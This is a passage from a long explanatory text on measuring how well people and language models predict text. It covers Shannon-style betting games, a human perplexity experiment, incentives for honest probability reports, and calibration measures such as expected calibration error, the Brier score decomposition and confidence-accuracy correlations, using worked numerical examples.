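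Maximising growth means maximising the average logarithm of the stake on the correct character, so the game is a betting version of the logarithmic scoring rule. But honest stakes are the best choice only for players who want their capital to grow steadily. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would stake everything on the character they thought most likely each time, just as the player paid by the stated number should always say 100.

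The final capital gives an estimate of the entropy. If the player starts with one dollar and has S dollars after n characters, the estimate in bits per character is

log₂ 27 − (log₂ S) / n

For example, a player who always bets half their capital on the correct character multiplies it by 13.5 each time, which gives an estimate of 1 bit.

According to the textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (2006), 12 people bet on 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, the book Shannon had used. In *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* (1997), Kontoyiannis gives the individual results as 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character, while Mahoney gives 1.3 to 1.7. At 1.29 bits, one dollar would have grown to more than 10⁷⁸ dollars, so the betting capital cannot have been real money.

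The group's result depends on how one combines the players. *Elements of Information Theory* gives 1.34 bits, the result of averaging the 12 final capitals if the best player held nearly all the money. *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) gives 1.25 bits for the players betting as a committee, slightly better than the best individual. A committee can do this because other members' bets dilute each person's mistakes.

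### The cost of misjudged probabilities

*Elements of Information Theory* proves that the expected estimate equals the true entropy plus a penalty for the difference between the stakes and the true probabilities. The penalty is zero if the stakes match the probabilities and positive otherwise. In the example with "e" and "a", the true entropy is 0.88 bits, and a player who splits the capital 70/30 will get that estimate on average. An overconfident player who splits it 90/10 will average 1.10 bits, and an underconfident one who splits it 50/50 will average 1.00.

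A player's result therefore depends on both knowledge of English and skill in judging probabilities. The final capital doesn't show whether the player who scored 1.90 bits had little idea which letters were likely, or had a good idea but staked too much or too little on it.

Mahoney suspects that Cover and King's players gave unlikely letters too much probability, as people tend to do with unlikely events. He sees the same tendency in the popularity of lotteries and insurance. A player who leaves 20% of their capital on letters that never come up adds about 0.3 bits per character to the entropy estimate. This explanation is plausible, but Mahoney takes the tendency from a psychology textbook and doesn't show that the players had it. His own estimate of the entropy, 1.1 bits per character or less, would mean that even the committee's estimate was too high. He got it by simulating Shannon's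 game with a language model that he calls crude.

The choice of passage matters too. All 75 characters came from one sentence, and Kontoyiannis asks how typical it was. His computer estimates for five fragments of the same length from Jane Austen's novels ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits. That is nearly as wide as the range among Cover and King's players, so their figures are better for comparing players on this passage than for measuring English in general. Mahoney adds that betting is tedious, which makes longer passages hard to use.

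### Choosing between two tokens

People can divide their betting capital among 27 characters but not among some 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues needed another method for their second experiment, which aimed to measure human perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average number of bits per token, where the bits are minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true token. A predictor that gives every true token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A rate of 1.34 bits per character is a perplexity of about 2.5 per character.

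Shlegeris and colleagues reject an often-cited estimate of 12 for human per-word perplexity because it didn't come from people's predictions. The researchers who produced it asked people to rate how human various sentences looked, then fitted a curve to the results of weak language models and extended it far beyond them to reach a "human" value.

In the new experiment, 54 people read passages of web text and saw two candidates for the next token. One was the true token, and the other came from GPT-2 small, an early language model. For example, after the words "The marketing director for the" in a news story, the candidates were "Prairie" and "Hay". Players gave the chance that the first candidate was the true token by choosing 1%, 99% or a multiple of 10% from 10% to 90%. They earned $15 for 120 rounds, which took about half an hour, and the game showed them a score.

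Such comparisons can reveal the probability a person gives to the true token without asking about it directly, which would give the answer away. Suppose the only possible next words are "hive", "swarm" and "bee", and the true one is "swarm". If a player thinks "hive" is twice as likely as "swarm", and "bee" is half as likely as "swarm", the words have relative weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. These add up to 3.5, so the player's probability for "swarm" is 1/3.5, or about 29%.

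Doing this in full for 50,000 tokens would take too many comparisons, so Shlegeris and colleagues used a sample of about ten rival tokens per passage and corrected for GPT-2 small producing some rivals much more often than others. They also pooled the answers by assuming that all players had the same probabilities in mind, so the result can't show how well calibrated any one player was.

Using a language model created another problem. Suppose a player thinks that "hive" has a 30% chance of coming next and "swarm" 10%. On those beliefs alone, the right answer for "hive" is 75%. But if the player thinks the model produces the two words at the same rates, it is just as likely that the author wrote "hive" and the model produced "swarm" (0.3 × 0.1) as the other way round (0.1 × 0.3). A shrewd player would then answer 50%, which would not show which word the player expected.

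To prevent this, Shlegeris and colleagues used a logarithmic reward and multiplied it by the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the example, the reward counts three times as much when "hive" is correct as when "swarm" is, so the best answer is 75% again. They also set the reward for answering 50% to zero to make the score easier to read. The instructions told players to imagine the wrong token had been chosen at random from all the others.

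Measured human perplexity was higher than GPT-2 small's. This held when Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the 84 of 120 questions whose true token was a word, and when they repeatedly left out a random half of the players. But they warn that the method is very sensitive to poor calibration, and that the figure is probably high partly because people are bad at giving probabilities rather than bad at predicting text. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. If the scoring led them to give answers they didn't believe, their measured perplexity would be too high.

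The fixed percentages may also have inflated the figure. A player who was certain of the true token still had to give each rival at least 1%. If the player had done so for all 50,000 tokens, the true token's calculated probability would have been only about 0.2%. The actual effect was much smaller, because a sample of ten rivals rarely includes the far-fetched ones. For a fair comparison, the researchers also rounded the language models' answers to the same 11 percentages.

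Rounding all the answers further, to five levels and then to three, raised the models' perplexity considerably but hardly changed the players'. This suggests that the players weren't conveying much with the finer levels. It doesn't prove that the original 11 were enough, because coarser levels also turn a mistaken 99% into 80% or 90%, which raises perplexity less.

In the other direction, the method tends to underestimate perplexity when there are few rivals per passage, because a small sample often misses the rare rivals that would raise the estimate most. In tests on language models whose true scores were known, its estimates were off by up to half a bit even with about 40 rivals per passage. The experiment is reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but it doesn't give a reliable value.

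### What happens when people see the incentives

Under a proper scoring rule, players earn the most on average by reporting what they believe, but those who dislike risk might well report something else. For example, under the quadratic rule, a player who is 70% sure of a guess and says so earns 91 cents if right and 51 cents if wrong. Saying 60% instead brings the two payoffs closer together, at 84 and 64 cents, and lowers the average by only one cent.

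*The Binarized Scoring Rule*, by Hossain and Okui, presents a way around this. The researcher varies the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount paid. The 91 and 51 cents become a 91% and a 51% chance of winning, say, $8. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of the prize should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. To know what an honest answer would be, they told the students the probability, such as an eight-in-ten chance that the selected urn was red rather than blue. The students only had to report that number back. The researchers told all of them that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning $8, but showed only some of them the exact chances of winning with each answer.

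Seeing the exact incentives made students report less honestly. Those who saw them gave a false number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true probability was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%. More than half of the false reports from students who saw the incentives lay between the true probability and 50%. One student explained choosing 50% "because you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". The 75% figure is correct, but an honest answer would have given an 84% chance when the known probability was 80%.

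Another group started without the details, but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. When the true probability wasn't 50%, their rate of false reports rose from 20% in the first two rounds to 41% in the last two. A calculator that showed the overall chance of winning for every possible answer made false reports less common, and they no longer leaned towards the middle. But students with the calculator still misreported more often than those who saw no details. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the middle, but only by reanalysing the same data.

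This bias could easily mislead a study of word guessing. If someone believes a guess has a 30% chance of being right and reports 40%, they will look overconfident, but they will look underconfident if they report 80% for an easy guess they believe has a 90% chance. Danz and colleagues found that such distortions can change a study's conclusion. They repeated a well-known experiment on competition and found, as the original had, that men were more overconfident than women. When they showed participants the details of the incentives, the difference disappeared.

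### When an unpaid rating does as well

Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people reported their beliefs better when paid than when unpaid, and better still when the payment followed a proper scoring rule. But in *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure beliefs, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) conclude that unpaid answers seem to be about as good as those given under rather complex incentives.

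Two online comparisons also favour simplicity. Both compared the binarized rule and a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism with answers given without such incentives. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, the player states the probability that their guess is right, and the computer draws a random probability. If the random one is higher, the player gets a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, the player wins if their guess is right. A player who believes 70% but says 50% might therefore have to swap their guess for a lottery with only a 60% chance of winning.

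*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) reports no difference in average accuracy between these methods and a flat fee when participants had been told the probabilities. The flat fee took the least time, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism was the hardest to understand. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found that both the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism and the binarized rule produced larger errors than unpaid answers, especially the binarized rule. Being good at reasoning about probabilities helped people with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism but not with the binarized rule.

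These results apply only partly to word guessing. People who have been told that the probability is 80% don't need to work it out, so the experiments show whether a payment distorts a belief but not whether it encourages someone to form a better one. A player judging "hive" has to consider which other words might fit, and a reward could make that effort seem worthwhile. The experiments by Cover and King and by Shlegeris and colleagues don't show whether it does, because neither compared rewarded players with unrewarded ones.

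An unpaid rating is probably good enough when people have nothing to gain by misstating their confidence and the instructions explain what the percentages mean, as in most cloze tests. Researchers can still score unpaid ratings with the quadratic or logarithmic formula. The case for rewards is stronger when people have a motive to exaggerate, as in a team game where the most confident player chooses the answer.

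Anyone who uses a scoring rule should tell players that honest answers pay best, and provide the formula only on request. Danz and colleagues did this with the 60 students who didn't see the incentives, and only one asked for the formula.

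## How is calibration calculated?

Suppose Eva fills in 100 missing words and rates her confidence in each guess. She uses only four ratings, which keeps the arithmetic short. The hit rate in the table is the share of guesses that were right.

| Stated confidence | Guesses | Right | Hit rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0 points |
| 30% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 10 points |
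| 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 20 points |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points |
| 47% on average | 100 | 34 | 34% | 13 points |

A calibration curve is a graph of such a table, with stated confidence along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. Eva's curve joins four points: 10% confidence with a 10% hit rate, 30% with 20%, 60% with 40%, and 90% with 70%. A perfectly calibrated person's points would all lie on the diagonal, where the two percentages are equal. Eva's first point is on the diagonal and the other three are below it, so she is overconfident at every level except 10%. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence.

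Her curve also rises all the way, so her confidence ratings help distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones. If the curve were flat, she would be right as often at 10% confidence as at 90%.

### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. Eva's mean confidence is (20 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.47 and her accuracy is 34/100 = 0.34, so her overconfidence is 0.13.

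Expected calibration error, a measure from machine learning, is the average gap between confidence and hit rate, whichever way the gap points. If w is the share of all guesses at a given level, c the stated confidence and h the hit rate, then

expected calibration error = Σ w × |h − c|

where Σ means adding up over the levels. For Eva, this is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.13. It equals her overconfidence because she isn't underconfident at any level.

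Overconfidence and expected calibration error differ when someone is underconfident about some guesses and overconfident about others, because these gaps cancel out in the first measure but not in the second. Suppose Finn gives the same ratings as Eva, but gets 8 right at 10%, 15 at 30%, 12 at 60% and 12 at 90%. That makes 47 right answers, so his overconfidence is zero. But he was right 40% of the time when he said 10%, and only 60% of the time when he said 90%. His expected calibration error is 0.24, nearly twice Eva's.

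Expected calibration error has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues made the same complaint in 1976 about the overall calibration measures then in use. It is best to report both numbers and the curve.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average penalty under the quadratic scoring rule. When Eva is 90% confident, her penalty is 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. Her Brier score over all 100 guesses is 0.203. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, and someone who was always certain and always wrong would score 1.

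The score is hard to interpret because it mixes calibration with resolution and with the person's overall hit rate. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to separate them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation, starting with the guesses at a single confidence level. Their average penalty equals (c − h)² + h(1 − h). For the guesses Eva rated at 90%, that is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. The 0.04 is the penalty for saying 90% when the hit rate was 70%. The 0.21 would remain even if she had said 70%, because she gave right and wrong guesses the same rating.

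If H is the overall hit rate, the average of h(1 − h) across the levels equals H(1 − H) minus the average of (h − H)². The whole formula is therefore

Brier score = H(1 − H) + Σ w(c − h)² − Σ w(h − H)²

| Stated confidence | Average penalty | (c − h)² | (h − H)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0576 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.0196 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.0036 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.1296 |
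| Weighted average | **0.2030** | **0.0230** | **0.0444** |

The uncertainty, H(1 − H), depends only on the proportion of guesses that were right. For Eva, it is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244. Her miscalibration is 0.0230 and her resolution is 0.0444, so her Brier score is 0.2244 + 0.0230 − 0.0444 = 0.2030. Resolution is subtracted because higher resolution is better, while a lower Brier score is better. The names can be confusing because Murphy called miscalibration "reliability" and many psychologists call it "calibration", although a higher value means worse calibration.

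Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, explains these numbers more intuitively. Suppose each of Eva's ratings were replaced with the hit rate at that level, so that her 30% became 20%, her 60% became 40% and her 90% became 70%. Her Brier score would fall from 0.2030 to 0.1800, and the difference is her miscalibration. If she had instead said 34% every time, her score would be 0.2244. This is 0.0444 worse than the score for the corrected ratings, and that difference is her resolution.

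Calibration alone is easy to achieve, as *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) points out. Like Ada, who rated every guess at 30%, Eva would be perfectly calibrated if she always said 34%. Her expected calibration error would be zero, but so would her resolution, and her Brier score would be worse than with her overconfident ratings. Even if she had to estimate her hit rate from 100 earlier guesses of the same kind, her miscalibration would average only about 0.002 in the long run.

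As with Ben, anyone who knows Eva's habits can correct her miscalibration. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert note that this kind of statistical correction cannot improve resolution. The corrected score of 0.1800 also looks somewhat better than it should, because the corrections are tested on the same guesses they came from. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that this method makes the best achievable score look too good.

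Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, report that miscalibration and resolution both rarely exceed 0.10. They also describe dividing resolution by uncertainty, its highest possible value. This makes it easier to compare people whose tests differed in difficulty. For Eva, 0.0444 / 0.2244 is about 0.20, so her ratings account for about a fifth of the variation between right and wrong guesses.

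A person can score well on any of these measures without guessing well. For example, someone who wrote nonsense in every gap and gave each answer 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score, so researchers should always report accuracy as well.

### How many guesses are enough?

Eva's hit rate of 70% at the highest level is based on only 20 guesses. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a hit rate, is √(h(1 − h)/n), where h is the hit rate and n is the number of guesses. Eva got 14 out of 20 right, so her standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. If her long-run hit rate at this level were 80%, she would still get 14 or fewer right about one time in five. If it were 90%, that would happen about one time in 90. She is probably overconfident when she says 90%, but it isn't clear by how much.

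The estimate of her overall overconfidence is more reliable because it uses all 100 guesses. Its standard error is about 4 points, so her 13 points of overconfidence are unlikely to be due to chance. But 100 guesses are too few for a reliable calibration curve. In early simulations by Lichtenstein and colleagues, a person said 20% when the actual hit rate was 35%, and 80% when it was 70%. On a 100-item test, that person could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated.

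Small samples can also make a well-calibrated person look poorly calibrated, because expected calibration error includes gaps between confidence and accuracy that are due to chance. Someone who used the same ratings as Eva and was perfectly calibrated in the long run would still get about 0.06 on average from 100 guesses. The value expected from chance alone is therefore a better baseline than zero.

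Murphy's terms have the same bias, and the statisticians Ferro and Fricker published a correction in 2012. At each level, it subtracts the part of the squared gap expected from chance. For Eva, the correction lowers miscalibration from 0.0230 to 0.0157 and resolution from 0.0444 to 0.0394, and raises uncertainty slightly to 0.2267. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on 100 simulated sets of 250 forecasts. The usual formulas overestimated both miscalibration and resolution by about 0.003 on average, and the correction reduced the average errors to about 0.001 or less. In a small sample, the correction can give impossible values, such as negative miscalibration.

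The number of guesses a test needs depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Fox, McDonogh and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, had people play a phone game in which they chose the picture with more dots and rated their confidence. Forty rounds were enough to estimate a player's average confidence reliably. In a smaller experiment, they measured each player's discrimination in two sets of 40 rounds, and the two results were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). The game adjusted its difficulty to keep players' accuracy similar, so average confidence was a good measure of bias. In a word test, the hit rate also varies, and estimating it takes more guesses.

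Even a long test may not measure a lasting trait. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures and found that, for most of them, people's scores agreed poorly when they took a test again, although scores from the two halves of a single test agreed very well.

### Grouping the ratings

If Eva had used a slider, she might have given 61% once, 64% twice and 67% once. A hit rate based on one guess is always 0% or 100%, so researchers usually group similar ratings into bins, such as 60–69%. They then compare each bin's average rating with its hit rate.

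Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose Eva rates ten guesses at 61% and gets eight right, and rates ten more at 69% and gets five right. Her average rating in the bin is 65%, and she was right 13 times out of 20, which is also 65%. She looks perfectly calibrated, although she was 19 points off at both ratings. Narrow bins avoid this but contain fewer guesses, so chance affects the result more. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) suggests using the narrowest bins that still give a good chance of detecting miscalibration. His formula for the number of bins applies to forecasts of continuous quantities, such as temperature, and doesn't carry over directly to right and wrong guesses.

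Binning can also change the total of Murphy's parts, so that it no longer equals the Brier score. Suppose a researcher merges Eva's 10% and 30% ratings into one bin and her 60% and 90% ratings into another. Her expected calibration error stays at 0.13, but her resolution drops from 0.0444 to 0.0324, and the parts add up to 0.2138 instead of 0.2030. The total changes because Eva gave two different ratings within each bin. Siegert explains that parts calculated from bins add up to the Brier score of a person who gave each bin's average rating every time.

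*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proposes a method without bins. A researcher sorts the guesses by rating and subtracts each rating from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so a right guess at 60% gives +0.4 and a wrong one gives −0.6. The researcher then multiplies each result by its neighbour's, adds up the products and divides by the number of guesses. For a well-calibrated person, positive and negative products cancel out in the long run. An overconfident person has too many negative results, and an underconfident person has too many positive ones. Both lead to too many positive products, because multiplying two results with the same sign gives a positive number.

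The total estimates the average squared gap between confidence and hit rate. Unlike the usual calculation, it never overstates that gap on average. Its main version assumes that no two ratings are equal, which is unrealistic because people like round numbers. But the same idea works at each level of a fixed scale. Averaging the products over all pairs of guesses with the same rating gives exactly the corrected miscalibration of 0.0157 found above.

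*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted function that estimates the hit rate for any rating. To measure the average absolute gap, the function only has to identify whether the person is overconfident or underconfident at each rating, even if its estimated hit rates are inexact. Confusing the two matters little where the gap is small.

Another way of splitting the Brier score, by the psychologist J. Frank Yates, needs no bins at all. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, explains how it works. For Eva, it gives

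0.2244 + 0.0781 − 0.1164 + 0.0169 = 0.2030

These are the variance of the outcomes (which equals the uncertainty), the variance of her ratings, twice the covariance of ratings and outcomes, and her squared overconfidence. Variance measures how widely numbers spread. Covariance measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy is based on it. But only average overconfidence has its own term, and Finn's would be zero.

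Most of these difficulties come from ratings that can take any value. Chatterjee and Barber explain that with such ratings, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of expected calibration error without assumptions about how smoothly the hit rate changes with the rating, however many guesses there are. A scale with 11 fixed ratings avoids this problem.

### Different people, repeated guesses and trick items

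Pooling several people's guesses can give a smoother curve, but it can also hide how well each person is calibrated. Eva got 12 of the 30 guesses she rated at 60% right. If someone else got 24 of 30 right at the same rating, their combined hit rate would be 60%. The pooled curve would show perfect calibration at that rating, even though Eva was overconfident by 20 points and the other person was underconfident by 20. A researcher who pools guesses should therefore also calculate each person's overconfidence separately.

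Repeated guesses at the same word add less information than they seem to. If someone in Adams's experiment misread a word at the first of its ten flashes and wrote the same wrong answer every time, one mistake would count as ten. The standard error formula assumes the guesses are independent, so it would make the results look far too precise. Adams found that people were strongly underconfident, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have held back high confidence ratings because they knew they would see the word again.

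They also warn about "deceptive" items, which most people get wrong. One example is the question of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Someone who picks Ireland can't give it less than 50% on a half-range scale, so if most people choose wrongly, the group can't be well calibrated. In a cloze test, a gap where the novelist wrote "swarm" and nearly everyone expects "hive" has a similar effect. One such gap among 100 does little harm, but almost anyone can look overconfident on a test with only five gaps if three of them are deceptive. Pooling more people doesn't help, since they all face the same deceptive gaps. Adding more gaps would help, especially if the researcher chose them at random.

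### When several words are acceptable

Every formula so far needs a rule for deciding which guesses are right, and a poorly chosen rule can make expected calibration error misleading. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* how this happens when people give different answers to the same question. Someone could predict the exact share of people giving each answer to the sentence about bees, including 43% for "hive". If a researcher counts only the most popular answer, "hive", as right, the 43% looks like underconfidence by 57 points, even though the prediction was exact.

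Ilia and Aziz (2024) applied this argument to next-word guessing in *Predict the Next Word*. They used 55 short English passages in which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points. They treated the share of people who gave the most popular word as the group's confidence in it. When they also counted that word as the right answer, the group's expected calibration error was 0.60, because the group was then always right but its average confidence was only about 40%.

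When Ilia and Aziz instead counted the author's original word as right, the error was 0.14 for the group and 0.02 for GPT-2 small. They conclude that the measure is unreliable for this task, because GPT-2 small reproduced the variety of people's answers poorly. That conclusion is too broad. The 0.02 shows that the model's probabilities accurately predicted how often its most probable word was the author's, which is useful to know even though it doesn't measure how well the model matches people.

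Ilia and Aziz measure the gap between predicted and actual shares with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a player predicts that 60% of people will write "hive", 20% "swarm", 10% "bee" and 10% "nest". The actual shares were 43%, 19%, 9% and 8%, with 21% for all other words. The differences are 17, 1, 1, 2 and 21 points, so the distance is half of 42 points, or 0.21. Even two groups of people don't match perfectly. When Ilia and Aziz randomly split the human answers into two halves, the average distance between the halves was 0.42, compared with 0.64 between GPT-2 small and people.

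Nobody in the experiment stated how confident they were, so the group's error of 0.14 isn't evidence that people misjudge their guesses. Although 43% of people wrote "hive", they weren't necessarily each 43% sure. One may have been certain, while another may have nearly written "nest".

The rule for scoring people's ratings has to match the question they were asked. If they rated the chance that their word was the original one, expected calibration error is a sensible measure even when several words would fit, because a good judge allows for the alternatives by giving a lower rating. If they estimated what percentage of other people would give the same word, the researcher should compare each estimate with the word's cloze probability. This can be done for each sentence separately, without grouping the ratings into levels or bins. For example, a player who says 60% for "hive", which has a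 cloze probability of 43%, is 17 points too high.

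## What does the correlation between confidence and accuracy show?

Many studies summarize a set of confidence ratings with the Pearson correlation, r, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is 1 if they rise together perfectly, −1 if one falls perfectly as the other rises, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. For Eva's 100 guesses, the correlation between confidence and accuracy is 0.44. It would be almost the same if all her percentages had been exactly right, even though 0.44 looks mediocre.

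### Calculating r when guesses are right or wrong

To calculate r, count each right guess as 1 and each wrong one as 0. If c is the rating of a guess, y is its outcome, C is Eva's mean rating (0.47) and H is her overall hit rate (0.34), then

r = Σ(c − C)(y − H) / √[Σ(c − C)² × Σ(y − H)²]

with each sum running over all 100 guesses. A right guess rated at 90% adds 0.43 × 0.66 = 0.28 to the sum on top. A right guess rated at 10% takes away 0.37 × 0.66 = 0.24. The three sums come to 5.82, 7.81 and 22.44, so r is 5.82 / √(7.81 × 22.44), or 0.44.

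Because the outcome has only two values, the formula can be rewritten as

r = (M₁ − M₀) × √(H(1 − H)) / s

Here M₁ is the mean rating of the right guesses, M₀ is the mean rating of the wrong ones, and s is the standard deviation of all the ratings. Eva's right guesses averaged 64% and her wrong ones 38%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so the formula again gives 0.44. Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation, and metacognition researchers often call the same number phi.

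### Why a perfectly calibrated person can have a low r

Suppose Eva had halved every rating, so that 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% became 5%, 15%, 30% and 45%. Both s and the gap between M₁ and M₀ would halve, so r would still be 0.44. But she would be underconfident by 10.5 points instead of overconfident by 13. The correlation measures discrimination, so we can't use it to tell whether someone's ratings are too high or too low.

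Replacing her ratings with the true hit rates (10%, 20%, 40% and 70%) would make her calibration perfect, and r would still be 0.44.

The reason is that the covariance of ratings and outcomes becomes very simple under perfect calibration. Covariance is the average product of rating and outcome, minus the product of their averages. Among guesses rated at c, a calibrated person gets a share c right, so the average product is the average of c². The average outcome equals the average rating. The covariance is therefore the average of c² minus the square of the average rating, which is the variance of the ratings. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

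r = standard deviation of ratings / standard deviation of outcomes

For the corrected ratings, this is 0.211 / 0.474 = 0.44. Squaring it gives 0.20, the share of uncertainty that Eva's resolution accounts for.

A calibrated person can reach an r of 1 only if they rate every guess 0% or 100%, and all the 0% guesses are wrong and all the 100% guesses are right. A perfectly calibrated person who used all 11 ratings from 0 to 100 equally often would have an r of 0.63. If half their ratings were 20% and half were 40%, r would be 0.22. Ada said 30% every time, so her r is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

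The limit is especially low in two-option tasks where people score near chance. The listener who recognised one Japanese pair in ten and guessed the rest at random would have an r of only 0.30, even with ideal ratings of 100% for the recognised pairs and 50% for the guesses. No calibrated person with the same score of 55% could have a higher r.

Juslin, Olsson and Winman made this argument in 1996 about eyewitnesses who pick a suspect from a police line-up. Each witness makes one choice and gives one rating, so researchers calculate r across witnesses. Wixted and Wells (2017) recount that early experiments mostly found correlations between 0 and 0.20, which suggested that confidence was nearly worthless as evidence. In 1995, a meta-analysis found 0.41 among witnesses who had picked someone. The 1996 paper showed that r could be low or high under perfect calibration, depending on how witnesses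 were spread over the confidence levels, but later papers still cited 0.41 as proof of a weak relationship.

A court wants to know how often witnesses are right at each level of confidence, which can't be worked out from the correlation between confidence and accuracy. Wixted and Wells illustrate this with 30 imaginary witnesses who rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The correlation is 0.36, yet witnesses who say 5 are right 80% of the time and those who say 1 are right 33% of the time.

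A low r still means that a person's confidence ratings are a poor guide to which of their guesses are right. This is true of a calibrated person whose r is 0.22, even if nobody could have judged those guesses better.

The opposite mistake is to correlate averages. Eva's four ratings and her four hit rates have a correlation of 0.99 because the points of her calibration curve lie close to a straight line. In the example of the 30 witnesses, averaging raises r² from 13% to 96%. A correlation between averages does not measure how steep the line is. Hit rates of 33%, 34%, 35% and 36% at four evenly spaced ratings would give a perfect correlation, even though the ratings would be almost useless.

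### Across guesses, across people or across items

"Confident guesses are more often right" and "confident people are more often right" sound alike, but one can be true and the other false. Suppose three people fill the same three gaps:

| | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Mean confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 70%, right | 10%, wrong | 70%, right | 50% | 2 of 3 |
| Hana | 60%, wrong | 80%, right | 70%, wrong | 70% | 1 of 3 |
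| Ivo | 80%, wrong | 90%, right | 70%, wrong | 80% | 1 of 3 |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 60% | 70% | | |
| Right | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | | |

All three people were surest of the guesses they got right. The correlation across each person's own guesses is 1 for Gus and 0.87 for Hana and Ivo. Across people, the correlation is −0.94, because Gus was the least confident and got the most right. Across items, it is −1, because the gap that people felt least sure about was the one that most of them filled correctly. Pooling all nine guesses gives a correlation of 0.45, which mixes these three relationships and doesn't measure any of them separately.

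Such reversals are a form of Simpson's paradox. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue that they are more common than psychologists think, and most likely when someone draws conclusions about individuals from differences between people, or vice versa.

The correlation between confidence and accuracy across a person's own guesses measures discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates right guesses from wrong ones. The correlation across people also depends on how each person uses the confidence scale. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989), in *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence*, cite a face-recognition experiment in which people who were confident when right also tended to be confident when wrong. The correlation between people's average confidence when right and their average confidence when wrong was 0.51 for mugshots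 and 0.70 for line-ups.

The correlation across items shows whether people are more confident about the gaps that more of them get right. It depends heavily on which items the researcher chose, because on items that most people get wrong, people can be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Koriat (2018) found this with two-option questions.

Smith and colleagues compared two of these correlations in the same data. They showed 96 students slides of a car hitting a pedestrian, then asked two-option questions about what had happened. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and the analysis used 38 of the questions. The correlation (r) for each student across the questions averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.21 to 0.60. The correlation for each question across the students averaged 0.14 and ranged from −0.32 to 0.44. The second correlation is a further variant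 because it compares people on one question at a time instead of comparing their overall averages.

Smith and colleagues concluded from these figures that confidence is a poor guide to which witnesses are accurate and to which of a witness's statements are correct. They checked that neither scores nor ratings were bunched at the top or bottom of the scale. But the students averaged 63% correct, and even a perfectly calibrated student with that score could have had an r of at most about 0.45. The students' discrimination was therefore weak, but not as weak as comparing 0.17 with 1 would suggest.

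Pooling participants' guesses can change a study's conclusion. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people's confidence with that of language models, using 3,218 guesses from 164 people. It measured discrimination, or how well confidence separates right guesses from wrong ones, with the area under the ROC curve, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With everyone's guesses pooled, people scored 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.76, a difference that could have been chance. When the area was calculated for each participant and then averaged, people scored 0.83 and ChatGPT 0.77, a statistically reliable difference. Pooling probably lowered the human score because people use the confidence scale differently. If Dev gives wrong guesses 75% and Cara gives right ones 60%, the pooled data rank Dev's wrong guesses above Cara's right ones, even if each of them discriminates perfectly.

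### How the choice of words changes r

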